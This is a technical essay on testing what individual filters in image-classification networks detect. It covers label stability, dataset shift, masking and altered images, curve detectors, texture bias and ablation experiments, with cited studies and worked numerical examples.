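In ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave a unit a label other than its most common one in about one round in five. In ConvNeXt-Base this happened in nearly three rounds in four, so a single published label for one of those units would be largely arbitrary. Some of a unit's labels may still mean nearly the same thing. As the number of images varied between 100 and 50,000, CLIP-Dissect labelled one ResNet-50 unit "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage", which presumably all describe printed words.

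Yan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the chance that the set contains the right label, assuming that the right label is on the original list and beats every other label by a fixed margin. Neither assumption would hold for a filter that responds to half a wheel and a strip of road. They also treat the rounds as independent, although all 100 reuse the same photographs. If every dog in the collection wears a collar, all the rounds may agree on "collar" for a filter that responds to necks. Stability within one collection is therefore a minimum requirement, and the harder test is to repeat the process on a different collection.

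### When the photographs come from somewhere else

Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to label the units of one scene-recognition network twice, first with photographs from ADE20K, a collection of scenes, and then with photographs from Pascal, which has more pictures of people and animals. Both collections are part of Broden. In the network's second-to-last layer, 123 units got a label from each collection, and for about half of them the two labels were quite different. The paper's main text reports 60 such units, and its appendix reports 69.

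| Unit | Label from ADE20K (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (0.082) | Potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | Runway (0.07) | Aeroplane (0.189) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.069) | Horse (0.171) |
| 257 | Tent (0.042) | Bus (0.279) |

The labels within each of the first two rows describe much the same pictures, so the differences between them are harmless. The differences in the other two rows matter. Someone who tested unit 257 only on Pascal would have found an IoU of 0.279, which is high for this method, and would have had good reason to call the unit a bus detector.

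One explanation is that these units respond to both things. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 units had an IoU above the usual threshold of 0.04 for both of their labels. But IoU drops when a thing is rare, even if the filter behaves the same way.

Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of those in ADE20K. A filter that fires on 80% of photographs with a dog and 4% of those without would get 960 hits, 240 misses and 352 false alarms in 10,000 Pascal photographs, for an IoU of 0.62. In 10,000 from ADE20K, it would get 40 hits, 10 misses and 398 false alarms, for an IoU of 0.09. Another label could easily score higher on ADE20K. Network Dissection's threshold also changes, because it depends on the filter's values across the collection.

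So a change of label doesn't prove that the unit behaves differently on the new photographs. Recall and the false-positive rate are better for comparing collections, since neither depends directly on how common the part is. If the dog filter keeps its 80% recall and 4% false-positive rate in both collections, only the mix of photographs has changed. If its recall falls to 30%, the filter probably depends on something the second collection lacks.

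Ramaswamy and colleagues note that bedroom images in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while those in ADE20K show the whole room. A filter for pillows and a filter for sleeping cats might therefore be hard to tell apart on Pascal but easy on ADE20K.

They recommend labelling units with photographs similar to those that trained the network. To measure the similarity, they suggest retraining only the network's last layer on the new photographs, with the original network's answers as the target, and checking how often the retrained and original networks agree. Agreement was 75.7% for ADE20K and 63.7% for Pascal, so ADE20K is somewhat closer to the training photographs, but neither is a close match.

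For a filter in a network trained on ImageNet, the best first test would therefore use ImageNet photographs that the network has not trained on. Photographs from a second source can then show how far the label applies. The crosswalk unit, for instance, was fairly reliable on photographs of crossings but missed several computer drawings of them, so "crosswalk in a photograph" would be a safer label than "crosswalk".

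## Can altered images tell a part from an edge or a texture?

New photographs can show that the label "dog head" still predicts when a filter fires, but they can't easily separate the head from the fur, outline and body that nearly always appear with it. Photographs of similar-looking things, such as sheep and rugs, help, but these differ from dogs in many ways at once. By editing an image, a researcher can change one thing at a time, for example by covering the head and leaving the rest of the fur, or by keeping the outline and removing the fur.

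### Eight versions of the dog

The table lists eight images for testing the filter that outlined the dog on the lawn. It also gives the response to expect from four ideal filters. "Response" means the highest value in the map.

| Image | Edge filter | Fur filter | Whole-dog filter | Dog-head filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Head masked with a grey patch | Strong | Strong | Weaker | Weak |
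| Head alone on grey | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Black silhouette of the dog | Strong | None | Depends on how much it relies on shape | Depends on how much it relies on shape |
| Line drawing of the dog | Strong | None | Depends on how much it relies on shape | Depends on how much it relies on shape |
| Patch of fur filling the frame | Weak | Strong | None | None |
| Head moved to an empty part of the lawn | Strong | Strong | Weaker | Strong, at the new place |
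| Sawhorse (similar outline, no head) | Strong | None | Weak | None |

The fur patch and the sawhorse are the quickest way to test the two simplest alternative explanations, that the filter detects fur or that it detects edges. Of the two images, a fur filter responds only to the patch, while an edge filter responds much more to the sawhorse than to the patch.

If a filter detects heads, its response should fall when the head is missing and stay high when only the head remains. Even if both happen, the filter may be responding to something smaller, such as the eyes. Masking only the eyes, and then everything on the head except the eyes, would test that. The collar also needs its own mask, because a patch that covers both the head and the collar can't show which one the filter responds to.

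Moving the head also tests whether the filter responds to a particular position, such as the middle of the picture, regardless of what is there. A head filter's peak will move with the head instead of staying at that position.

### Comparing with an equal area elsewhere

Covering any part of a dog removes fur and adds a grey patch, so a drop in the response is not enough. The comparison should be with a patch of the same size and shape somewhere else on the dog. Let *r* be the filter's response to the original photograph, *r*<sub>head</sub> its response with the head masked, and *r*<sub>control</sub> its response with the other area masked. The drop due to the head in particular, as a share of the original response, is

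(*r*<sub>control</sub> − *r*<sub>head</sub>) / *r*.

The four filters might give these invented values:

| Filter | Original | Head masked | Hindquarters masked | Drop due to the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Fur | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0% |
| Whole dog | 10 | 6 | 7 | 10% |
| Dog head | 10 | 2 | 9 | 70% |

When the dog's head is masked, the highest value in the whole map is a better measure than the value over the head. Masking the head would lower a fur filter's value there too, making it look like a head detector. The fur filter's highest value barely changes, because the rest of the dog still has plenty of fur.

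The hindquarters are a better control than the middle of the flank because they also touch the dog's outline. The dog should also be large in the picture. In the original example it is 96 pixels long, and a number near the top of AlexNet depends on a region about 70 pixels across, so masking the hindquarters could affect numbers quite close to the head. Cropping the photograph and doubling the dog's size would reduce this overlap. The comparison then needs repeating on many dogs to get an average drop.

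### What happens when parts are blacked out

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran a masking experiment on all 105 of their PASCAL-Part parts, but they measured the network's score for the object instead of one filter's response. For each part, they took every image that contained it, set the pixels inside the part's hand-drawn outline to zero, and averaged the drop in the score. They had already subtracted the average image, so zero is an average colour, although they describe the parts as blacked out.

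The parts that mattered most varied with the object: doors and wheels for cars, windows for buses, and only the wheels for bicycles. Covering the torso lowered the score a lot for horses and cows but less for cats and dogs. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that networks rely on parts that are usually visible and look similar across examples. Photographs of pets are often close-ups that hide the body, and dogs' torsos vary a lot with breed.

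The drop in the score correlated with the part's size relative to the object (0.87) and with the average precision of the best set of fifth-layer filters for that part (0.65). The researchers take the second correlation as evidence that the network learns filters for the parts that help it most.

Size could explain most of that figure, however. A larger mask removes more of the object, and larger parts also get higher APs (the correlation, as noted earlier, is 0.7). The standard formula for the correlation that remains when size is held constant gives

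(0.65 − 0.87 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.87²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.12.

The result is sensitive to rounding and is valid only if the three published correlations use the same measures of size and AP. But with 105 parts, 0.12 is hard to distinguish from zero. Masking an equal area elsewhere on each object would have tested directly whether the part mattered beyond its size.

The experiment also doesn't test any particular filter. If covering a wheel lowers the score for "bicycle", the network uses something about wheels, but that information could be spread over dozens of filters. The same masked images would test a single filter if the researcher recorded that filter's response instead of the score.

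Another problem, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues mention, is that the boundary of the covered part stays visible. A blacked-out wheel is still a disc where a wheel should be, so a filter that responds to round outlines might respond just as strongly. A rectangular patch over the wheel would hide the outline, but it would also hide some of the background. The control patch should then be a rectangle of the same size and shape.

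### Curves drawn to order

The most complete test of units with artificial images concerns curves, a much simpler feature than a dog's head. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in a middle layer of InceptionV1 that seem to respond to curves, each most strongly at a different angle. They did much of the work on a single unit, 3b:379.

Many of the photographs that activate this unit most strongly show clocks, so someone who looked only at those might call it a clock detector. To check the whole range of responses, one of the researchers sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the unit's values, into four groups: curves at about the right angle, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images with no curve. Strong responses came almost entirely from the first group.

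Strong responses are rare, though, and most of the images he labelled as curves would produce only a weak response or none. Cammarata and colleagues thought labelling errors among the weak responses would dominate recall, so they didn't publish a precision–recall curve and instead weighted each response by its size. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output, and the researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors or noisy images that make the unit misfire. Labelling errors are plausible, since a second method revealed faint curves in some images he had labelled as having none. But 45% is a lot to attribute to errors and noise, and photographs alone don't settle the matter.

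Drawings avoid the labelling problem, because whoever draws a curve knows its angle and radius. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves over a range of angles and radii and recorded the unit's response. Plotting the response against one property of the image gives a tuning curve. The response peaked at the unit's preferred angle and fell off on either side, but the unit responded to a wide range of radii. The best drawings raised its response to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. These drawings were plain arcs with no clock face, so a clock face can't explain the response. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

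They also tested the closest rival explanation, that the unit responds to any edge with the right orientation. It responded weakly to straight edges. With drawings of two straight lines meeting at an angle, it responded when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled that curve. When they rounded the corner step by step, the strongest response rose at each step. So the unit responds somewhat to edges, but more to curves.

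*Curve Circuits* (2021) builds on the explanation with a small network whose weights people set by hand to detect curves. The network's responses to drawn curves approximate those of InceptionV1's units over a range of radii and angles. The explanation is therefore much stronger than a label, because people can use it to build a working copy.

Drawings can also mislead. In tests with drawn curves, unit 4a:406, in a later layer, looked like another curve detector, though it also had some unexplained responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues would have mislabelled it if they had used only drawn curves. Similarly, clocks could have misled them about 3b:379 if they had used only top images.

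A dog's head is harder to draw to specification than a curve, because two numbers describe most of what matters about a simple arc, while a head varies in breed, pose, lighting and expression. One option is to use a fixed set of simple shapes and look for a pattern in the responses. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* takes 362 shapes from experiments on V4, an area of the brain's visual cortex, and presents them to single units of an artificial network. This method can show that a unit prefers, say, a bulge at the upper left, but connecting the bulge with ears would take a further test on photographs.

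### Texture against shape

A silhouette removes an object's texture, such as fur. A stricter test pairs the object's shape with a conflicting texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the outline of one category with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was about 96% for people, about 43% for AlexNet and about 22% for ResNet-50.

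This makes fur a plausible alternative to the head as the feature the dog filter detects. But the experiment measured the networks' final answers, and hidden filters can carry information that those answers don't reflect. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) found that shape could be read out of hidden layers even in networks that classified mostly by texture. They also found that changes to the training images, such as milder cropping and added blur and colour distortion, could produce networks that classified mostly by shape.

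Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to tests that force a choice between two cues. They weakened shape, texture and colour separately and measured how much recognition suffered. They conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, the shape of small regions rather than the overall outline. This fits the idea that filters detect parts better than the 2019 result did, although a local shape could equally be a fragment of a part, such as half an ear or the corner of a jaw.

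Both designs can be used to test a single filter. A researcher could give a dog's head a tree-bark texture and cover a teapot in dog fur. A fur filter should respond to the teapot, and a head-shape filter should respond to the bark-textured head. A filter that responds to neither might need both cues together, and a real dog-head filter could well behave like that, so weakening one cue at a time may be more informative than setting the two against each other.

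### Pictures generated from the label

Editing photographs takes time, so some researchers now give the label to an image generator and test the filter on the pictures it produces. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) compares a unit's values on generated pictures with its values on ordinary control photographs, using two scores. AUC, the measure that came to 72% for the fence unit, is here the chance that a generated picture gets a higher value than a control. MAD is the difference between the two average values, divided by the standard deviation of the control values.

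The method was checked on units in the output layer, where each unit has a known category. Across four networks, the correct label got an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and a random label got 0.44 to 0.49. The networks responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures than to real ones of the same category, but the two ranges of responses overlapped heavily.

This is good evidence that the scores can reject a completely wrong label. In hidden layers, scores also differed widely between labelling methods. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, labels from MILAN had an average AUC of 0.44, while those from CLIP-Dissect had 0.95. Some of MILAN's labels were phrases like "white areas", which a generator can't easily draw, so a low score may reflect the generator as well as the label. Scores were also lower in earlier layers, where units tend to respond to simpler patterns that are hard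 to name.

This test puts filters that detect parts at a disadvantage, because Kopf and colleagues average each map into one number. Suppose a head filter gives 10 at four of the 169 positions in AlexNet's last map and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 0.24. A filter that gives only 2 at the 24 positions covering the whole dog, and 0 elsewhere, has a higher average of 0.28. Using the highest value in each map instead would avoid this.

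### Why the labels come out too specific

Oikarinen and colleagues object that tests of this kind favour labels that are too narrow. The generated pictures all fit the label, but nobody has checked the controls, so some of them may fit it too. Such controls have little effect on AUC and MAD, but a label that covers only some of what excites the filter can also score well on both. In the missing-labels test, the score equivalent to this AUC fell noticeably for only 53% of units, and MAD for 60%.

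Suppose a filter gives 10 for any animal's head and 0 for everything else, and 20% of the control photographs show an animal's head. Pictures generated for "animal head" score higher than 80% of the controls and tie with the other 20%. Kopf and colleagues' formula doesn't count ties, so "animal head" gets an AUC of 0.80. "Dog head" also gets 0.80. If the filter gives 11 for poodle heads and no control shows one, "poodle head" gets a perfect 1.00, although it is the worst description of the three.

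*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of score to search for labels. The program has a language model propose a label, generates five pictures of it, and feeds the unit's average response back to the language model for another try. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a broader label, the program keeps whichever label scored highest. For one unit, the search started from "pool table" (0.88) and found "weightlifting" (1.46). The broader label, "table-based exercise", scored only 0.66, so the program kept "weightlifting", even though the unit also responded to pool tables. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search can settle on just one of several things that excite a unit.

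Their labels reach an average AUC of 0.95 on the *CoSy* test, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. The search and the test use the same image generator, which could inflate the result. Searching with a different generator lowered the AUC only to 0.93, so the shared generator explains only a small part of the lead.

They also ran a test without generated pictures, in which an image-and-text model estimated how well each label fitted every photograph in a collection. The average correlation between those estimates and the units' responses was about 0.05, slightly higher than for the other methods but close to zero. The estimates are noisy and most labels describe rare things, so even a correct label might not score high. Still, an AUC of 0.95 doesn't mean that a label predicts the unit's behaviour on ordinary photographs.

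Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using both generated images and real photographs. Generated images are suitable for measuring recall, because researchers can make as many dog heads as they want. Real photographs are better for measuring precision, because people can look at the ones that make the filter fire and count how many contain a dog's head. The F1 score then combines recall and precision.

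Generating images of dogs also doesn't by itself show whether a filter detects the head or the fur, since a generated dog's head is normally furry. But it could supply hard-to-photograph examples that have only one of the two, such as a hairless dog or a fur-covered chair.

### When the edit itself changes the response

An edited photograph differs from the images the network was trained on. A grey patch has sharp borders, a cut-out head has an unnatural outline, and a silhouette has no surface detail at all. The filter's response may change because of these flaws rather than the change the researcher intended.

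Image-editing programs can now remove an object and fill in the background, which looks more natural. Zaigrajew and colleagues used such a program to remove whatever the unit's label named from photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching unit's response to nearly zero. But in other cases the program left part of the object in place or changed something unrelated. It also sometimes returned a picture at a different resolution, which they suspect lowered responses by itself. They conclude that someone still has to inspect the edited pictures.

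The equal-area comparison also helps here, provided that both pictures go through the same program. If removing the dog's head lowers the response by 70% and removing a flowerpot of the same size lowers it by 65%, the editing is probably responsible for most of the drop. Recording the responses of the other 255 filters in the layer is useful too, because a drop that they all share suggests that the picture has disrupted the whole layer.

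Different fills have different flaws, so a result that holds for a grey patch, a blurred patch and a painted-in background is more convincing than a result from only one. Each condition also needs many slightly different images, because Cammarata and colleagues found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift a unit's response by several standard deviations.

A strong response to an odd picture is usually easier to interpret than a weak one. If the filter responds strongly to a line drawing of a dog's head, it can't depend on fur. If it doesn't respond, it may depend on fur, or the drawing may be too unlike a photograph for the earlier layers to pass on anything useful.

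## What does switching the filter off show?

Calling a filter a dog-head detector also implies that the network uses the filter's response to recognise dogs. Researchers usually check this by ablation, which means switching the filter off and measuring how much worse the network does.

### The procedure

For one filter and the class "dog":

1. Run the network on a photograph of a dog and record its score for "dog".
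2. Run it again, but replace the filter's whole map with zeros, or with its average over many photographs, before passing the layer's maps on.
3. Subtract the new score from the old one.
4. Average the difference over many photographs of dogs.

Some researchers measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, instead of averaging scores. Accuracy is easier to interpret but less sensitive. If removing a filter cuts the score for "dog" from 0.9 to 0.6, the network still classifies the image as "dog", so accuracy doesn't change.

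A large drop in the score means that the network uses the filter, but it doesn't show what the filter responds to. Removing a first-layer edge filter can lower the score for "dog" because the later filters that respond to ears and legs depend on edges. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that removing units from early layers did more harm than removing them from later ones in all three networks they tested. Receptive fields in early layers are too small to contain most parts, so a filter's importance to the network isn't evidence that it detects a part.

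### Nine filters out of 256

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues applied this procedure to the fifth layer of their AlexNet, using zeros as the replacement. They called a filter discriminative for a class if removing it lowered the class score by more than twice the standard deviation of the 256 filters' average drops. These are the roughly nine influential filters per class mentioned earlier. There were 105 such filters across the 16 object classes, so each one mattered for only one or two classes.

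The number nine means less than it seems to. If the drops were normally distributed noise around zero, about six of the 256 filters would still pass. A better test is to remove the filters together:

| Filters removed | Average drop in the class score (from 69.2) |
|---|---|
| The discriminative ones (about 9) | 48.6 |
| All the others (about 247) | 28.8 |

Switching off nine filters picked out by noise would not remove 70% of the score. The drop per filter is about 5.4 points for the discriminative group and 0.12 for the rest. The total drops for the two groups add up to 77.4 points, which is more than the full score of 69.2, so they aren't separate shares of it. If the score can't go below zero, some of it must depend on having both groups on at once.

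The discriminative filters matched parts far more often than the layer as a whole did (40% against 7%), and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that the network uses parts as powerful cues. That is probably right, but part of the gap may come from how active the filters are. If a filter barely responds to cars, setting its map to zero can't change the score for "car" much, and annotators are unlikely to see a part in such a faint map. It would be fairer to compare the discriminative filters with other filters that are equally active.

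The influential filters also differ by object. For bicycles, the five most influential respond on the wheels, some only on a section such as the bottom. For cats, they are mostly on the head, and for cars, they are spread over the whole body. Another 30% of the influential filters respond to something that isn't a named part, mostly pieces of parts or several parts together.

### Do selective filters matter more?

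Morcos and colleagues asked whether the filters that respond mainly to one class are the ones the network needs. They measured each unit's class selectivity with the index on which the butterfly unit scored 0.92, and measured how much the network's error grew when they set the unit to zero. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the increase in error was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of the correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units mattered no more than others.

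They conclude that studying highly selective units may be misleading. They also note that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as parts.

Six of CIFAR-10's ten classes are animals and four are vehicles. Suppose a perfect leg filter has an average response of 10 on every animal class and 0 on every vehicle class. Its highest class average is 10, and its average over the other nine classes is 50/9, or 5.6. Its selectivity is therefore (10 − 5.6) / (10 + 5.6), or about 0.29. Because the index would rank even this perfect leg detector as fairly unselective, a weak correlation between the index and damage is little evidence about part detectors.

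Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, raise the different objection that overall accuracy hides losses in particular classes. They took an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene and removed a fifth-layer unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

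A large loss in one class has little effect on overall accuracy because each of the 365 classes has the same number of test images. A 23-point loss in one class lowers the overall figure by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. The overall drop of 0.2 points corresponds to a net loss of about 73 points summed across all classes, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of those points.

Other units had similar effects. Removing one that responds to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In a copy of the network trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responds to wheels reduced accuracy most on classes in which wheels are an important part. For more than half of the fifth-layer units in the scene network, removing the unit cut accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

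Each unit's worst loss is the largest across 365 classes, so it partly reflects luck. If removing a unit changed the answers on 10 of each class's 200 test images, for better or worse at random, the largest loss would be about 5 points. Losses of 23 or 50 points are therefore real, but a loss of 6 might not be. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with only 50 test images each, so the same rate of random changes would make the largest loss about 10 points.

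As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of units, like those in the Network Dissection experiment, one at a time. The worst class losses were smaller than when they removed single units, even though there were just as many opportunities for chance to inflate them.

They also confirmed the earlier result that class-selective units matter less for overall accuracy, but found that switching these units off did more damage to the worst-hit class. The two groups therefore agree on most of the measurements but disagree about whether a unit that is vital for a few classes counts as important. For someone asking about a dog-head filter, the relevant measurement is the drop in accuracy on dogs.

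When a unit was switched off, its class selectivity predicted the largest accuracy drop in any one class better than its match to a labelled concept did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that units that match a concept well spread their contribution over many classes. One would expect this of a part detector, since many kinds of object have wheels or legs.

### Snow, trees and ski resorts

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units* applied the class-by-class approach to the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes. For each class, it ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one lowered the network's accuracy on the training images. It then removed groups of units and tested the network on held-out images.

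For "ski resort", the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table gives the network's balanced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where 50% is chance:

| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% |

Averaged over all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. A few units therefore provide most of this layer's information about a given class.

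Removing the 20 ski-resort units also slightly reduced accuracy on other scenes. Accuracy over all scenes fell from 53.3% to 52.6%, a drop of 0.7 points. Ski resorts are one of 365 classes, so misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. The other classes must account for the rest.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* concludes that the detection of objects by these units "is not spurious". The experiment shows that the network needs the units, and the overlap scores show that their regions match snow or trees to some degree. But nobody tested whether the "tree" unit matters more for recognizing ski resorts in photos with trees than in photos without them. If the unit responded to rough dark textures in general, removing it might lower accuracy on ski resorts just as much.

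### Training a network to do without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that ablation can't settle whether networks need selective units, because it removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. They changed selectivity during training instead. Training normally minimises the network's error, and they minimised

error − *α* × (average class selectivity of the units).

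A negative *α* penalises selective units, and a positive one rewards them.

With *α* at −1, the average selectivity of a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and its accuracy on new images rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 kept its accuracy when its selectivity was reduced by a factor of 2.5, and lost about two percentage points when it was reduced by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and at *α* = 5 the ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

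Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had just moved the selectivity from single units into mixtures of units. They searched for the most selective mixtures and found that these had become less selective too.

This is good evidence that a network can recognise objects without class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. A network that has learned to rely on a dog-head filter can lose accuracy on dogs when that filter is switched off, even though different training would have produced a network that never needed it. The penalty also applied to class selectivity, which the perfect leg filter mostly lacks. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing class-selective units does more damage early in training than later, so the effect of switching off a filter may also depend on when in training researchers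 do it.

### Activity is not influence

More recent work distinguishes how strongly a unit responds from how that response affects the network's output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each channel of a ResNet-50 raised or lowered the network's top score on 50,000 photographs. It then uses a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together.

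Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely related to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels left the network able to accurately classify only black widows. Choosing channels by activity instead of contribution meant removing more of them to destroy the network's ability to recognise a class.

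One reason is that a filter can be highly active all over the dog and still lower the score for "dog", for instance because it mainly supports "sheep". Removing it would then raise the score. The overlay looks the same whether the filter raises or lowers the score.

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) describes another way a filter can matter. Shu reconstructed pictures from single channels in the deepest layers of four networks and found that each picture kept much of the scene, including the background. The object stood out only after he added the channels together using the network's own positive and negative weights, which cancelled much of the content they shared. If this is right, removing a channel could make the network worse at recognizing a dog by leaving some of the lawn uncancelled, even if the channel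 doesn't respond to any part of the dog.

### A test that depends on the part

Ablating a filter can help test whether it detects a part if the researcher compares images where the part is visible with images where it is hidden. If the network uses a filter because it responds to wheels, removing it should reduce the network's performance a lot when the wheels are visible and very little when they aren't. Removing an edge filter should reduce performance by about the same amount in both cases.

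For a possible wheel filter and the class "car":

1. Make two versions of each car photograph, one with the wheels covered and one with an equal area of bodywork covered. Both then have a patch, but the wheels are visible in only one.
2. Measure the loss in the score for "car" when the filter is off, separately for each version.
3. Subtract the average loss with the wheels hidden from the average loss with the wheels visible.
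4. Do the same for perhaps 20 other filters from the same layer that are about equally active on cars.

In a made-up example, the average score with every filter on is 70 when the wheels are visible and 50 when they are hidden.

| Filter switched off | Loss, wheels visible | Loss, wheels hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible wheel filter | 6.0 (8.6% of the score) | 1.0 (2.0%) | 5.0 |
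| Edge filter | 5.0 (7.1%) | 4.8 (9.6%) | 0.2 |
| Whole-car filter | 7.0 (10.0%) | 5.0 (10.0%) | 2.0 |
| Average of the 20 matched filters | 2.0 (2.9%) | 1.5 (3.0%) | 0.5 |

An ordinary ablation uses only photographs with visible wheels. It would make the whole-car filter look the most important and the edge filter look nearly as important as the wheel filter, but the last column distinguishes the filters.

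Hiding the wheels lowers the score before any filter is switched off, so the drops are compared as percentages of the starting score. Switching off the whole-car filter lowers the score by a tenth whether or not the wheels are hidden, so its difference of 2.0 comes entirely from the lower starting score. Switching off the wheel filter lowers the score by 8.6% when the wheels are visible but by only 2.0% when they are hidden, and the lower starting score can't explain that change.

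The matched filters show how large a difference an ordinary filter produces. If the wheel filter's difference is larger than all 20 of theirs, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, or about 5%, provided the researcher picked the filter before seeing these results. Someone who tested all 256 filters and reported the best one would need new photographs to test it again.

A good result still leaves some doubt about whether the filter detects wheels. The patch over the wheels also covers tyres, hubs and the shadow under the car, and a filter for any of these could produce the same numbers. The test measures whether the network's use of the filter depends on something in that area. Finding out what that is still requires the near misses and altered images from the earlier tests.

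Covering the wheels with a grey patch might also suppress the filter, or remove something that had been suppressing it. *What is Missing?* (2026) pasted patches into images and found that nearly every channel in the final layer (all 512 in VGG-19 and 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50) responds differently when the patch is the kind that activates it least than when the patch is random. Comparing the filter's own map with and without the grey patch would reveal any change, and repeating the test with a different fill would show whether the patch caused it.

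### When nothing happens

The network may use a filter even if switching it off has no effect. Suppose two filters both give 10 when a wheel is visible and 0 when it isn't, and the next layer adds their values but caps the total at 10. When a wheel is visible, the total stays at 10 if either filter is switched off alone, but falls to 0 if both are switched off. Testing the filters one at a time would suggest that neither matters, although together they carry all the information about wheels.

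Leavitt and Morcos say this redundancy could explain some of the conflicting results. They cite Amjad and colleagues (2018), who found, like Morcos, that selective units mattered little when removed one at a time, but got results that favoured selectivity when they removed units cumulatively.

One remedy is to remove filters in groups, but 256 filters form 32,640 pairs and far more larger groups. Zhou and colleagues used a greedy search, which first removes the unit whose loss lowers the class's accuracy most, then repeats with the remaining units. Removing five units this way lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random groups made almost no difference. However, a greedy search would miss A and B, because removing either one alone doesn't lower accuracy. To test a claim about wheels, it makes more sense to remove every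 filter that passed the response tests for wheels, and compare the drop in accuracy with that from removing equally large groups of matched filters.

A network's redundancy depends on how it was trained. Dropout, a training method that switches off units at random, keeps the network from depending too much on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with half of its fifth-layer channels off at each step, removing any one unit did much less harm, even to the class it affected most, and far fewer of the layer's units counted as interpretable under Network Dissection. So the same ablation score can mean different things in networks trained differently.

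Switching off a filter may also appear to have no effect because the researcher tested the wrong class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some not at all. Switching off a dog-head filter might not affect how well the network recognizes dogs in general, but it might stop the network from telling two breeds apart.

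### What to put in the filter's place

There is no neutral way to switch a filter off, because the next layer still receives some number from it. If the filter would rarely produce that number, the network may fail only because its later layers have never received such an input.

Zero is an ordinary value for a filter that is usually inactive, but the average may not be. A filter that gives 10 on one image in 20 and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.5, which it never produces. Putting 0.5 in every image is like adding a faint wheel to all of them. A filter that is always active, however, never produces zero. If it gives exactly 10 on every image, it carries no information, and replacing its value with the average changes nothing. Replacing it with zero could lower the score a lot and make the filter look important.

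Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods on their CIFAR-10 networks by removing more and more maps, and found that averages did significantly more damage than zeros. This may be because many of the filters are inactive most of the time, though they didn't test that explanation. They used zeros from then on. For a single filter, it is safer to report both results and add a third, replacing the filter's map with its map from another randomly chosen photograph. The filter does produce that map, although it may not fit with the other maps in the layer.

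### Turning the filter up

The reverse experiment is to raise the filter's activity and see whether the network behaves as if the part were there. The clearest published examples come from networks that generate pictures. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units* examines one that generates churches and their surroundings, in addition to a classifier. Switching off the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the walls and windows behind the trees. Forcing on 20 door units at one spot usually added a door of suitable size and style if the spot was in a building, but almost never added one if it was in the sky or a tree.

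These results are easy to check because the door is visible in the picture, but a classifier outputs only scores. Raising a filter's value far enough will probably change some score, no matter what the filter responds to. The raised value should therefore stay within the range the filter reaches on real photographs, and matched filters should get the same increase.

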